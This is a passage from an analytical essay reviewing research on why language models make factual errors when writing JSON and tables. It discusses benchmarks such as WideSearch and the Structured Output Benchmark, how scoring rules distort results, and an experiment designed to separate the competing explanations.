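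*REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) compares two ways of extracting facts from Mistral Small 24B. In the direct version, the model recalls the facts and writes the JSON in one step. In REAP, it first works through written steps designed for each relation. For a country's borders, it checks east, west, south and north in turn. For awards, it makes six passes, most covering a different period. Software then extracts the list from the text, using the model only when simple rules fail.

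The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The scores are average F1 on 475 validation items:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full REAP system | 0.65 |
| Without splitting long requests into parts | 0.59 |
| Without the check for empty answers | 0.57 |
| Facts and JSON requested directly | 0.43 |

Many of the direct version's errors were on facts the model knew. On land borders, its F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.98 for the full system, so the model could evidently name most neighbouring countries when it worked through them. One low score is therefore not good evidence for the coverage explanation.

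The direct version lacked the reasoning steps and the detailed instructions as well as the separate formatting stage, so the gain of 0.22 doesn't isolate the effect of writing JSON, either. Bui and colleagues did not test a version that reasoned the same way and wrote the JSON in the same reply. They attribute the gain mainly to the reasoning, which fits the earlier evidence that models do better when they answer before formatting.

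On the official test, REAP scored 0.62 and the organisers' baseline scored 0.30, but the baseline used a 9-billion-parameter model. REAP's results ranged from 0.95 for land borders to 0.23 for the capacity of stadiums and other venues. The model often confused a venue with a larger one of the same name, and the scorer rejected numbers more than 5% off. Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the capacity errors than for the border errors, although in some cases the model may have given the capacity of the wrong venue.

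The check for empty answers helped most where the model would otherwise have filled a gap with a false value. It raised F1 from 0.36 to 0.50 for cities of death and from 0.57 to 0.76 for the stock exchanges where companies trade. However, the prompt calls for an empty list both when a person is alive and when the model doesn't know where the person died, so a reader of the database could not tell those two cases apart.

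## Records filled from documents and search results

When a model fills in a record from memory, it may give a wrong value because it never learned the fact. Models also make many errors when the prompt contains the answer, and missing knowledge can't explain those. They usually write valid JSON and copy most values correctly, but they change some values, attach others to the wrong record, and often drop rows from long tables. The tasks here have an answer in the source, unlike Usman's forms, which required values that no document contained.

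### Valid JSON with wrong values

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, then scored the JSON they returned. The texts were 5,000 sets of Wikipedia paragraphs and transcripts of 209 PDF documents and 115 meetings. Using transcripts kept trouble with reading scans or recognizing speech from affecting the scores. Singh and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever the provider allowed it.

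Four of the seven measures concern structure: whether the reply fits the schema, how many of the expected fields it contains, how well its fields match the expected set overall, and whether each value has the right type. The other three concern content. Value accuracy is the share of expected values that the model gives exactly. Another measure gives partial credit for shared words, and the last counts only replies that match the answer key completely.

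These are the percentages for six of the models:

| Model | Wikipedia: fits schema | Wikipedia: value accuracy | Wikipedia: fully correct | PDFs: value accuracy | Meetings: value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 | 57.5 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.6 | 54.6 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.3 | 82.2 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 23.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 80.9 | 45.9 | 46.6 | 20.1 |
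| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 79.8 | 47.7 | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.8 | 69.3 | 37.6 | 42.7 | 8.8 |

On the Wikipedia questions, the median model's output matched the schema 97.5% of the time. The 16 models above 97% had value accuracies between 0.754 and 0.830. Singh and colleagues give the range for this group as 0.693 to 0.830, but the 0.693 belongs to GPT-OSS 20B, whose output matched the schema only 85.8% of the time.

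When the researchers enforced the schema with constrained decoding for three models on the meetings, value accuracy changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

The benchmark has no prose version for comparison. Its Wikipedia questions come from HotpotQA, where questions normally take a short answer, so the same models could have answered them in a sentence. The results therefore don't show how many of the errors come from writing JSON and how many from misreading the paragraphs.

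### Five kinds of error in one record

Singh and colleagues sort the failures into five types. Suppose the answer key describes a film director with this record:

`{"name": "Hal Ashby", "nationality": "American", "is_alive": false}`

Each type of error could occur in it:

| Error type | Part of a faulty reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Parse failure | `"is_alive": false` with no closing bracket | Software can't read the reply |
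| Schema violation | `{"director": {"name": "Hal Ashby"` | The reply has a level that the schema doesn't allow |
| Value error | `"nationality": "Italian"` | The structure is right and the fact is wrong |
| Missing field | No entry for nationality | The reply omits a value |
| Type mismatch | `"is_alive": "false"` | The value is text where the schema requires true or false |

The error categories overlap, since a wrong type or a missing required field also violates the schema. A program that checks only the schema would catch every error in the table except the Italian nationality. It would also miss an absent field if the schema made that field optional.

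In Singh and colleagues' worked example, the model writes "United States" where the answer key has "American". That reply scores 2/3 on value accuracy, although most readers would accept it. Their other examples include a real error, where a model gave a product's target age as 25 to 35 but the meeting participants had agreed on 15 to 35. They don't report how many of the rejected values are real errors. Partial credit raises GLM-4.7's score from 83.0% to 88.4%, but "25 to 35" would also earn partial credit.

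Two other rules lower the scores. Lists must be in the same order as in the key. On the Wikipedia questions, every value in a reply counts as wrong if the match between its fields and the expected ones has an F1 below 0.95. A reply that gives all seven values in a key plus one extra list entry has an F1 of 14/15, or 0.93, so it scores zero. The best model's true share of wrong values is therefore probably below 17%, even apart from mistakes in the key. The meeting scores are even harder to interpret, because the answers include lists of tasks and loosely worded decisions that a model could report correctly in other words or another order.

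### Right values in the wrong record

A model can also copy every value correctly but attach some of them to the wrong item. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Values, Wrong Places* with a task that requires no interpretation and that a short program can do without error. The model receives a shuffled list of records, each with four values and the identifiers of the groups it belongs to, such as a school, a class and a student. It must rewrite them as nested JSON, with students inside classes and classes inside schools.

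With 48 records in a five-level hierarchy, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. It got one of 24 tasks completely right, and the other models of similar size got none. With 16 records, the same models solved between 10 and 20 of the 24 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a record can go astray:

- In an *assignment error*, the hierarchy is sound but the record is in the wrong group, such as a student from Class 1 listed under Class 2.
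- In a *hierarchy error*, the model closes a bracket too early or too late, or otherwise misplaces a level, so that a whole school might end up outside the list of schools.

Of the misplaced values, 80.8% could be traced to a single source and destination, and in 98.6% of those cases the rest of the record had moved too. After such a move, a student's name and grade still match, so the record looks intact, but a count of students per class would be wrong.

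Models confused similar locations most often. In the main test, the same identifiers recur in different groups, just as several states have a Cook County. In one set of tasks, making every identifier unique cut Qwen3.5 9B's assignment errors from 111 records to 8, but most of its answers were still wrong because of missing and misplaced records. Telling models to check each record's full location before answering did not improve results significantly.

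The researchers then tried two repairs. They sorted the input so that members of a group came together in the order the output required, which spared the model from searching the list for the next one. Separately, they replaced the nested output with one entry per record, labelled with its full location, such as `/schools/s1/classes/c2/students/p7`. The model then had no long-running brackets to keep track of. These are the combined results for Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Ministral 3 8B on 48 new tasks each:

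| Input | Output | Records in the wrong group | Records outside the hierarchy | Missing records | Tasks fully correct, of 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Nested | 611 | 756 | 789 | 3 |
| Sorted | Nested | 6 | 1,704 | 4 | 76 |
| Shuffled | Full locations | 530 | 25 | 451 | 13 |
| Sorted | Full locations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 144 |

Sorting the input nearly eliminated assignment errors and missing records but more than doubled hierarchy errors. Writing out full locations nearly eliminated hierarchy errors, but most assignment errors remained. The researchers had predicted this pattern before they generated the tasks, which makes their explanation more convincing than one fitted to the results afterwards.

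Constrained decoding could also correct errors in the hierarchy, but only with a detailed schema. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the input and enforced the nesting, Ministral got all 48 tasks right. Gemma could no longer close a bracket early, but in 36 of the 48 tasks it stopped after one of the two top-level groups and left out half the records. It got every task right once the schema also required exactly two groups.

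Larger models did better. On tasks with 48 to 96 records, Qwen3.5 27B solved 60 of 72 and Gemma 4 31B solved 56, and both solved all 72 when the input was sorted. With the two repairs together, the three smaller models also solved all 48 tasks built from real protein data.

This is good evidence that models lose facts when they have to write many together, even when they don't have to recall them. It also supports the format-burden explanation, since changing only the form of the output removed nearly all the hierarchy errors. The repairs may help less when a model extracts records from prose, because it must work out the groups before the records can be sorted. Zhang and colleagues suggest extracting a flat list first, then sorting it, then building the hierarchy. Ordinary software could do the sorting and building.

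### Flight results copied by a travel agent

The same problem occurs in working software. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Hoang studied an AI travel agent that searches for flights. A search tool found the flights, and the model only had to present them. Hoang ran 50 searches in each of four conditions. In three of them, the model wrote the results as a Markdown table (plain text with simple formatting marks), a block of JSON, or JSON that the provider's software forced to fit a schema. In the fourth, software sent the results straight to the user's screen.

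The three formats written by the model scored between 0.87 and 0.89, which Hoang describes as corruption of 11% to 13% of the cells. On average they were about equally accurate, so JSON itself did not cause the errors, which included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows. The direct route scored 100% by construction and was 3.8 times as fast as the Markdown version.

The share of altered cells may be much lower than 11%. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count*, a follow-up by the same author, reports that the first study's scoring rule gives a table zero if it has the wrong number of rows, however many of its cells are right. Six such tables in 50 would lower the average to 0.88 even if every cell in the other 44 were correct.

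The follow-up tested whole conversations, in which a user narrows the results with requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept the flights in its context and rewrote the table after each request. In the other, the model only translated the request into filter settings, and software selected the rows. The first version gave a fully correct table in 45.7% of 339 replies and the second in 92.3%.

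Accuracy depended mostly on the number of flights. The model answered the afternoon request correctly 83% of the time when given only the first five rows of a set of results, but 6% of the time when given the first 100. The software filter was right in all of those trials. GPT-4o mini began to fail with fewer than 10 rows and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 10 to 25, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still got half its answers right with 198.

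In 96 of 99 failed replies that the researchers checked, the flights were real but the selection was wrong. In one conversation, the model listed 55 of 74 flights. When it was then asked for the afternoon departures, it returned 45 flights, although only 11 left in the afternoon. The tests therefore measure selecting rows as well as copying them, and a model that misjudged which departures counted as "afternoon" would also fail. The study comes from AwardWise, which runs the agent and already uses the software filter.

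### Tables filled from the web

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that have to find facts on the web before arranging them in a table. It has 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, whose answers are large tables. One asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The answer has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. The English tables average 939 cells and the Chinese ones 2,001. The researchers discarded any question that a model could answer completely from memory.

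WideSearch reports cell F1 (which it calls item F1), row F1, and the share of tables with no errors. Its row F1 works like RelationalFactQA's row score but also penalises extra rows.

A task that OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026) page describes shows how missing rows affect item F1. The model had to list clinics near an address in Fresno, California, with five columns. It found three of the six clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one of them. That makes 14 correct cells out of 15 returned and 30 expected, so

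$$\text{item F1}=\frac{2\times 14}{15+30}=0.622.$$

Correcting the hours would raise the score only to 0.667, while adding the three missing clinics with correct details would raise it to 0.967. Missing rows are generally the larger problem in WideSearch, where Wong and colleagues found recall well below precision in every part of the benchmark.

In the original tests, the best system completed 5.1% of the tables, a figure that the later conference version of *WideSearch* gives as 7%. In April 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Web2BigTable*, reported 38.5% for a system in which one agent divides up the task and others work on the parts at the same time. That is the highest published share of complete tables. The highest item score is 84.0%, from OpenRouter's August 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol:

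| System | Source | Item F1 | Row F1 | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, several agents | Wong and colleagues | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| One person working alone | Wong and colleagues | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20% |
| Web2BigTable | Huang and colleagues | 80.1% | 63.5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenRouter | 84.0% | Not reported | 21% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The people answered 20 of the questions, while GPT-5.6 Sol answered 100 and read excerpts from search results instead of full pages. Results also depend on the setup. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reran Web2BigTable and obtained an item F1 of only 73.8% and a row F1 of only 54.5%. It reports 80.3% and 56.5% for its own system.

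GPT-5.6 Sol does about as well as one person working alone, and both leave errors in about four fifths of the tables. Getting every cell right is hard in tables this large. If errors were independent, a model would need to get each cell right 99.83% of the time to fill 20% of 939-cell tables without errors. At 84% per cell, it would almost never fill one without errors. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 21 tables, so its errors must be concentrated in the others.

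Wong and colleagues argue that single facts are easy to find but getting all of them is hard. They had an agent built on Kimi K2 attempt each question up to 128 times and kept its best score. Item F1 approached 80%, but fewer than 20% of the tables were complete in any attempt. They picked the best attempt using the answer key, which a user couldn't do. Dividing the work among several agents helps somewhat. The *Kimi K2.5* (2026) report gives an item F1 on wide searches of 72.8% for one agent and 79.0% for several working in parallel.

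Most of the loss probably occurs in the search rather than in writing the table. *MExAS* (2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant document in a collection. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average F1 of 64.4%. When the researchers supplied the documents and asked only which were relevant, the agents averaged between 92.9% and 94.0%. Agents in WideSearch also sometimes filled gaps from memory after a failed search, so a cell in a table built from search results can still be wrong because the model never learned the fact.

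### Structured input and prose output

In one experiment, JSON made models more accurate when it was the input rather than the output. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, asked Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to write prose summaries of 30 basketball games from a log of every play. They supplied each log in three forms: the original descriptions, a table with one row per play, and JSON with a labelled entry for each play. They marked 3,312 errors by hand across the 180 summaries.

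| Form of the input | Approximate length in tokens | Errors per 100 words: Llama | Errors per 100 words: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Compared with the original descriptions, JSON cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen, and the table cut it by 54% for Llama and 51% for Qwen. The error totals include wrong numbers, names and events, as well as a small number of opinions, such as calling a shot a "pivotal moment".

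Sundararajan and colleagues built the table and the JSON with software that split each description into fields for the player, action, outcome, points and running score. Part of the improvement comes from this step, because a model reading the original text had to work out the fields for itself. The researchers also adapted the prompt to each format. The split into fields doesn't easily explain the difference between the table and the JSON, because both contain much the same fields. A possible reason is that JSON repeats the field name beside every value, whereas a cell in the 400th row of a table is far from its column heading.

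These results are consistent with the evidence that asking for JSON can lower accuracy, because they concern the format of the input, not the output. Labels in the input show what each value means. When the output has a required format, the model has to write the labels itself, keep the records apart and fill every required field. The basketball summaries had no such requirements. They were about 400 or 500 words long and covered games with more than 450 plays, so the models could leave out most of the log.

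The form of the input can still affect errors in structured output. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, sorting the input records, with nothing else changed, removed nearly all the assignment errors from the JSON the models wrote. Nobody has run the basketball test with both kinds of output, asking for a table of each player's points as well as a summary from each of the three forms of the log.

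## What a fair comparison has to hold constant

Even if someone asked for both a table and a summary of the same basketball games, the two scores would not be directly comparable. Suppose a row counts as right only if all its cells are right. A model that gets 90% of cells right should then get only about 59% of the rows right in a five-column table. If the same model answers 90% of short questions correctly, the 31-point gap between the two scores may come entirely from the scoring rule, not from any loss of accuracy in tables.

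### From cells to rows and tables

If each cell is right with probability $p$ and errors are independent, all $n$ cells are right with probability $p^n$. At 90% accuracy per cell, a row of five cells would be fully correct with probability $0.9^5\approx 0.59$. The average RelationalFactQA table has 135 cells. At 90% accuracy, fewer than one table of that size in a million would be fully correct, and even at 99%, only about one in four would be ($0.99^{135}\approx 0.26$).

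Real errors tend to cluster, which changes how many rows are entirely correct at a given cell accuracy. In a table of 100 rows with five cells each, 50 wrong cells give a cell accuracy of 90%. If every error falls in a different row, 50 rows are entirely correct. If the errors fall at random, about 59 are, and if they fill ten rows completely, 90 are.

Results for GPT-5 show how far independence holds in practice. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, Goh and Mueller (2025) report both the share of fields it got right and the share of documents with no errors, for four tasks that involve extracting data from a document:

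| Task | Fields per document | Fields right | Error-free documents if errors were independent | Actual error-free documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a data table | 7 | 95.6% | 73% | 76% |
| Financial entities | 7 | 94.9% | 69% | 70% |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 76.7% | 35% | 30% |
| Personal information | 56 | 97.9% | 30% | 46% |

The simple formula works well for the first two tasks. Its prediction is far too low for personal information, probably because most of the 56 categories are absent from any one text and the errors fall mainly in texts that contain many of them. The insurance result is slightly below the prediction, but the published figures are consistent with a sample of only 30 documents, so the difference could be chance.

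Errors cluster more strongly in large tables. On RelationalFactQA, GPT-4.1 had a cell F1 of 0.654. If errors were independent, its row score would be about 0.10, treating F1 as accuracy and using the average of 5.3 columns. Its actual row score was 0.247. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested web-search agents on 228 Korean tables, each with at least eight rows. GPT-5.5 had a row F1 of 53.7%, so if rows were independent, it should have completed fewer than 1% of the tables. It completed 19.3%, so some tables were evidently much easier for it than others.

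The same arithmetic affects comparisons between narrow and wide tables. The row score should fall as columns are added, even if the model recalls each value equally well. In Jeong's easiest group, the typical table has one key column and two others. In the hardest group, it has two key columns and five others. GPT-5.5's row F1 fell from 58.9% to 48.1%. If errors in the key are ignored, two cells that are both right 58.9% of the time are each right about 77% of the time, and five such cells would all be right only 27% of the time. GPT-5.5 did much better than that, so the fall is no evidence that extra columns made each value harder to find. (Many of the hardest tables cover sports seasons, which may be easier to look up.)

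### Right values in the wrong cells

Cell F1 avoids the problem of multiplying probabilities, but it can give credit for a wrong answer. For example, a table might have a column for whether each of ten people is alive. If five are alive and the model gets all ten wrong, its column still contains five "yes" and five "no" values, just like the answer key. A score that compares only the two collections of values would be perfect.

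*A-MapReduce* (2026) describes a cell score of this kind, in which the software may attach the column name to each value before comparing. This prevents credit for a value in the wrong column, but not for one in the wrong row. To prevent both, the scorer has to match rows by their keys first, as in WikiTabGen, where the model loses credit for the whole row if it words the key differently.

Scores with the same name can measure different things. Wong and colleagues use "item F1" for the accuracy of cells, while Jeong uses it for the accuracy of row keys. GPT-5.5's item F1 of 92.8% on the Korean tables therefore means it found nearly all the right rows, but its score for the other cells in those rows was 74.3%.

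### Which facts the test asks for

A model's score can change with the choice of facts, even when the format stays the same. El Hamdani and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B short questions from two collections. It scored an F1 of 32.3% on general questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages and 8.7% on a collection that includes specialised properties, such as a singer's voice type. If the second collection had been a set of tables, the gap of almost 24 points could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the format.

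Benchmark designers also choose facts by opposite criteria. Satriani and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to know, while Wong and colleagues, like Jeong, removed questions that a model could answer from memory. El Hamdani and colleagues left out dates and postal codes, which are common in tables. Adjusting the final scores cannot correct for these choices, so the short questions and the table have to cover the same facts.

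### Missing, declined and unreadable answers

Suppose two models each fill in six of ten cells correctly, but one leaves the remaining four blank and the other fills them with wrong values. Both get 60% of the expected cells right. But the first has a precision of 100% and a cell F1 of 0.75, while the second has 60% and 0.60. The choice of measure determines whether the scores differ and by how much, although a user would probably much prefer the table with the blanks.

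Short tests have the same problem. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. These are the results of the original model and two of the retrained versions on 1,000 SimpleQA questions:

| Version | Right | Declined | Right among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 81.2% | 18.1% |
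| Trained with FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 21.5% |
| Trained with FAITH | 4.9% | 0% | 4.9% |

The FAITH version has the highest overall accuracy of the three, but it gave wrong answers to 95.1% of the questions, compared with 15.4% for the original model. A table with no blanks could push the original model towards the same behaviour, and a comparison of overall accuracy would hide most of the increase in wrong answers.

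A scorer should therefore record omissions separately from wrong values, as the Structured Output Benchmark does. Singh and colleagues report that GPT-5.4's replies to its Wikipedia questions contained 99.6% of the expected fields, but only 82.5% of the values matched the answer key. Nearly all the lost points came from values that were wrong or worded differently. But in the US counties test, most of the loss came from missing rows. Jeong excludes cells for which no true value exists, so an agent that invents a value there is not penalized.

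Unreadable answers also need their own category. For 75.9% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 returned a table that Jeong's software could read, and its row F1 over all tasks was 28.8%. If every unreadable reply scored zero, its average on the readable ones was about 38%, close to GPT-5.4's 41.6%. The 38% may overstate Haiku's performance, because the tasks without a readable table may have been harder. But some of the unreadable replies may have contained correct facts that a person, or the judge in a short-answer test, would have accepted.

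### Near misses and alternative names

The tolerance for numerical errors ranges from 0.1% in WikiTabGen to 10% in RelationalFactQA. A population figure that is 4% too high would be marked wrong in WikiTabGen and correct in RelationalFactQA, as would the wrong area for Maricopa County.

For names, El Hamdani and colleagues tried to remove the problem by controlling how the model writes its answer. Their method, Retrieval-Constrained Decoding, first lists every value that a database records for the relevant property, across all subjects. If the question asks for the language of a television series, the list contains languages. It then blocks any token that would not continue a name on the list. The model can still choose the wrong language, but if it chooses the right one, the scorer will recognize it.

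Llama 3.1 70B's F1 rose from 32.3% to 46.0% on the general questions and from 8.7% to 32.0% on the more specialised ones. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary scoring greatly underestimates what models know, and some of their examples support this. When asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the model originally replied in a full sentence that it was made from marble, but the answer key has "Tuckahoe marble". With the list, the model gave the exact name.

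In another example, however, the model first wrongly gave the language of a series as Punjabi, then corrected it to Hindi when it had to choose from the list. This correction was unrelated to spelling. A short list of plausible values makes an open question more like a multiple-choice one and prevents the model from declining to answer.

To separate the two effects, the researchers replaced the short lists with a single list of 3.6 million names, which told the model much less about each answer:

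| Model | Ordinary decoding | List of 3.6 million names | List for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 29.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

The long list produced about two thirds of the gain for the smaller model but only a quarter for the larger one. The rest came from narrowing the choices. The long list also rules out full sentences and refusals, so even its share of the gain isn't purely a correction for names. A person or another model judging the original answers would have measured the scoring problem more directly.

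For nine of the agents, Jeong had GPT-5.4 mini review the names, places and free text that the software had rejected, and accept those that meant the same as the answer key. The software had already allowed for different units and levels of detail in dates. The review raised row F1 by 0.8 to 4.9 points. Stronger agents generally gained more, because more of their remaining "errors" were correct answers worded differently. Strict matching can therefore exaggerate how much accuracy a strong model loses in a table, particularly if a more lenient judge marks its short answers.

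### Mistakes in the answer key

Reference tables also contain errors, which accumulate across cells just as a model's errors do. If 1% of the cells in the answer keys are wrong, independently of one another, a perfect model would match every cell in only 26% of the 135-cell tables. It would score 99% on a short-answer test whose answer key had the same error rate.

Goh and Mueller, who work for the data-quality company Cleanlab, report that every public benchmark for structured output they examined was full of mistakes. Their article gives examples but no error rates. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a related kind of test, in which a model turns a question into a database query. The answer key is also a query, and if that query is wrong, running it produces a wrong reference table.

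Jin and colleagues had an AI agent check each example and human experts review the problems it found. They identified errors in 52.8% of 498 examples from the BIRD benchmark and 62.8% of 121 from Spider 2.0-Snow. One question was about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its query used a column that also counted kindergarten. Another query swapped latitude and longitude. The totals include ambiguous questions, so not every flawed example has a wrong table.

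Sixteen systems were retested on a random sample of 100 BIRD examples after the sample was corrected. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first. The rankings before and after correction had a correlation of 0.32, which was not statistically significant.

Satriani and colleagues took 11% of their questions from BIRD, along with the queries and expected tables. They used manual review mainly to choose suitable facts, so some of BIRD's errors may remain. Other designers have reduced such errors but not eliminated them. Singh and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their Wikipedia records still contained an error after a person and a language model had reviewed them. Jeong had a second agent list the rows again from the question alone to check that the reference table wasn't missing any.

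Missing entries in an answer key are harder to notice than wrong ones. If the answer key for a table lacks a correct row, a model that includes that row gets a lower precision score. In a short-answer test, a fact missing from the key never becomes a question, so the omission doesn't lower the model's score.

### Scoring claims in prose

Prose has no cells, so a scorer first has to decide what counts as a fact. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, established the usual approach with biographies. They split each biography into short statements with one piece of information each, then checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score is

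$$\frac{\text{number of statements that the source supports}}{\text{number of statements in the answer}},$$

averaged over all the biographies. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and the older InstructGPT scored 42.5%.

The denominator of this fraction depends on what the model writes, so the prose answer about the three US counties would score 100% without giving any of the exact areas that the table required. FActScore also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, and counting those refusals as zero lowers its score to 50.0% and shrinks its lead over InstructGPT from about 16 points to 8.

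Later methods try to account for what an answer leaves out. One common measure, F1@K, sets a target of $K$ correct claims. If an answer has $T$ claims, of which $S$ are correct, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{T},\qquad \text{recall}=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),$$

and F1@K is their harmonic mean. With a target of 20, an answer with ten claims, all correct, scores 0.67, and one with 20 correct claims out of 30 scores 0.80. With a target of ten, the first scores 1.0 and the second still scores 0.80, so the ranking reverses. Amatya and colleagues found that a different choice of $K$ could shift the scores of identical answers by more than 0.1. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures how many of the relevant facts an answer covers, and can give important ones more weight.

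The score also depends on how the software divides the text into claims. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of two sentences stating that France is in Europe and that it has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore, a widely used method, extracts two claims, while RefChecker extracts four, with separate ones for the year and the excluded territories. If only the year were wrong, the text would score 50% with VeriScore and 75% with RefChecker.

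TriQua keeps the year and the exclusion attached to the population figure, so the software can look up the right fact, but it marks each part separately. Its score here would be 75%. On 157 biographies, its scores differed from human annotators' scores by about eight percentage points on average, slightly less than the other two methods' scores did.

Extraction rarely misstates the original text. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check in which 409 of 410 extracted claims were faithful to the text and only three claims were missing. The larger problem is that extraction is inconsistent. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

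The choice of evidence matters even more. When they checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers. A true claim counts as unsupported if the evidence doesn't mention it. In a manual review of 300 claims, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting the cases on which both reviewers agreed. A difference of 20 points is larger than many of the losses that researchers attribute to tables or JSON. (Context can matter as much as evidence, as the GPTKB judges showed when they saw descriptions of the subjects.)

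A comparison with tables can avoid claim extraction if the tester lists the facts in advance, asks the model for all of them in prose, and checks the answer for each one. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did this with their paired short and long questions.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A suitable experiment would start with a set of reference tables that people have checked carefully. It would turn every cell into a short question with the same wording as the column description, including any units and date. The first version would ask for each fact alone, in prose, without reasoning first, and with permission to answer "I don't know". The other versions would change one thing at a time:

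- *Number of facts*: the model gives 5, 25 or 135 facts in one reply, with the rows named in the request and the facts in random order.
- *Format*: the model answers in JSON, with null allowed in place of "I don't know".
- *Escape option*: the model has to give a value for every fact.
- *Reasoning*: the model can work through the question before it answers.

Some factors also need to be tested in combination. JSON might not affect accuracy when the model gives one fact but reduce it considerably when the model gives 135, and requiring a value might have more effect in a JSON field than in a sentence. The token limit needs to be high enough for every reply to finish, so that truncated replies aren't counted as failures of recall. A further version could have the model list the rows itself, to measure omissions separately from errors in the remaining cells.

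Software would convert each reply into a list of subjects, properties and values. The same judge would then mark every fact as right, wrong, declined or missing, without knowing which format it came from. Replies the software couldn't parse would have their own category, and a person would check whether they contained the facts.

The model should also answer each version several times. If it recalls a fact correctly in 80% of attempts, then even if the table has no effect, there is a 16% chance that it will be right when asked for the fact alone and wrong in the table, and an equal chance of the reverse. The effect of the table is the difference between these two rates, and examples like Maricopa County illustrate only one of them.

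Cells from the same table are not independent evidence. With 100 tables of 135 cells each, the experiment would have 13,500 facts. But if the effects on any two cells in a table have a correlation of just 0.1, those facts provide about as much information as 940 independent ones. Adding more tables would therefore be more useful than making each table longer.

The five explanations predict different results:

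| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Facts that are right alone become wrong or missing as the number of facts grows, in prose as well as JSON | Accuracy per fact stays the same from one fact to 135 |
| Coverage | The model gets the same facts wrong in every version, including when asked for them alone | Most facts that are wrong in the table are reliably right alone |
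| Forced answers | Wrong values increase when the model can't decline, mainly for facts that it would otherwise decline | The number of wrong values is the same with and without the option |
| Format burden | JSON lowers accuracy even for the same number of facts and the same freedom to decline | Prose and JSON answers are equally accurate |
| Scoring | The gap shrinks when the same judge marks every fact | The gap stays the same under every reasonable scoring rule |

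Several of these causes could apply at once. Half of a model's errors might involve facts it never learned, while others might come from losing facts in long replies or guessing to fill a gap. Because the experiment marks individual facts, researchers could use it to estimate how much each cause contributes.

Coverage would still need a closer look, because a fact the model gets wrong every time may be one it has stored but can't recall. Reasoning would recover some of these facts, but it could also reduce errors caused by composition or format burden, so an improvement alone would not show which explanation is right. A larger improvement in JSON answers than in prose answers would point to the format, and a larger improvement in long replies than in single answers would point to composition. If all of them improve equally, reasoning is probably just making the facts easier to recall.
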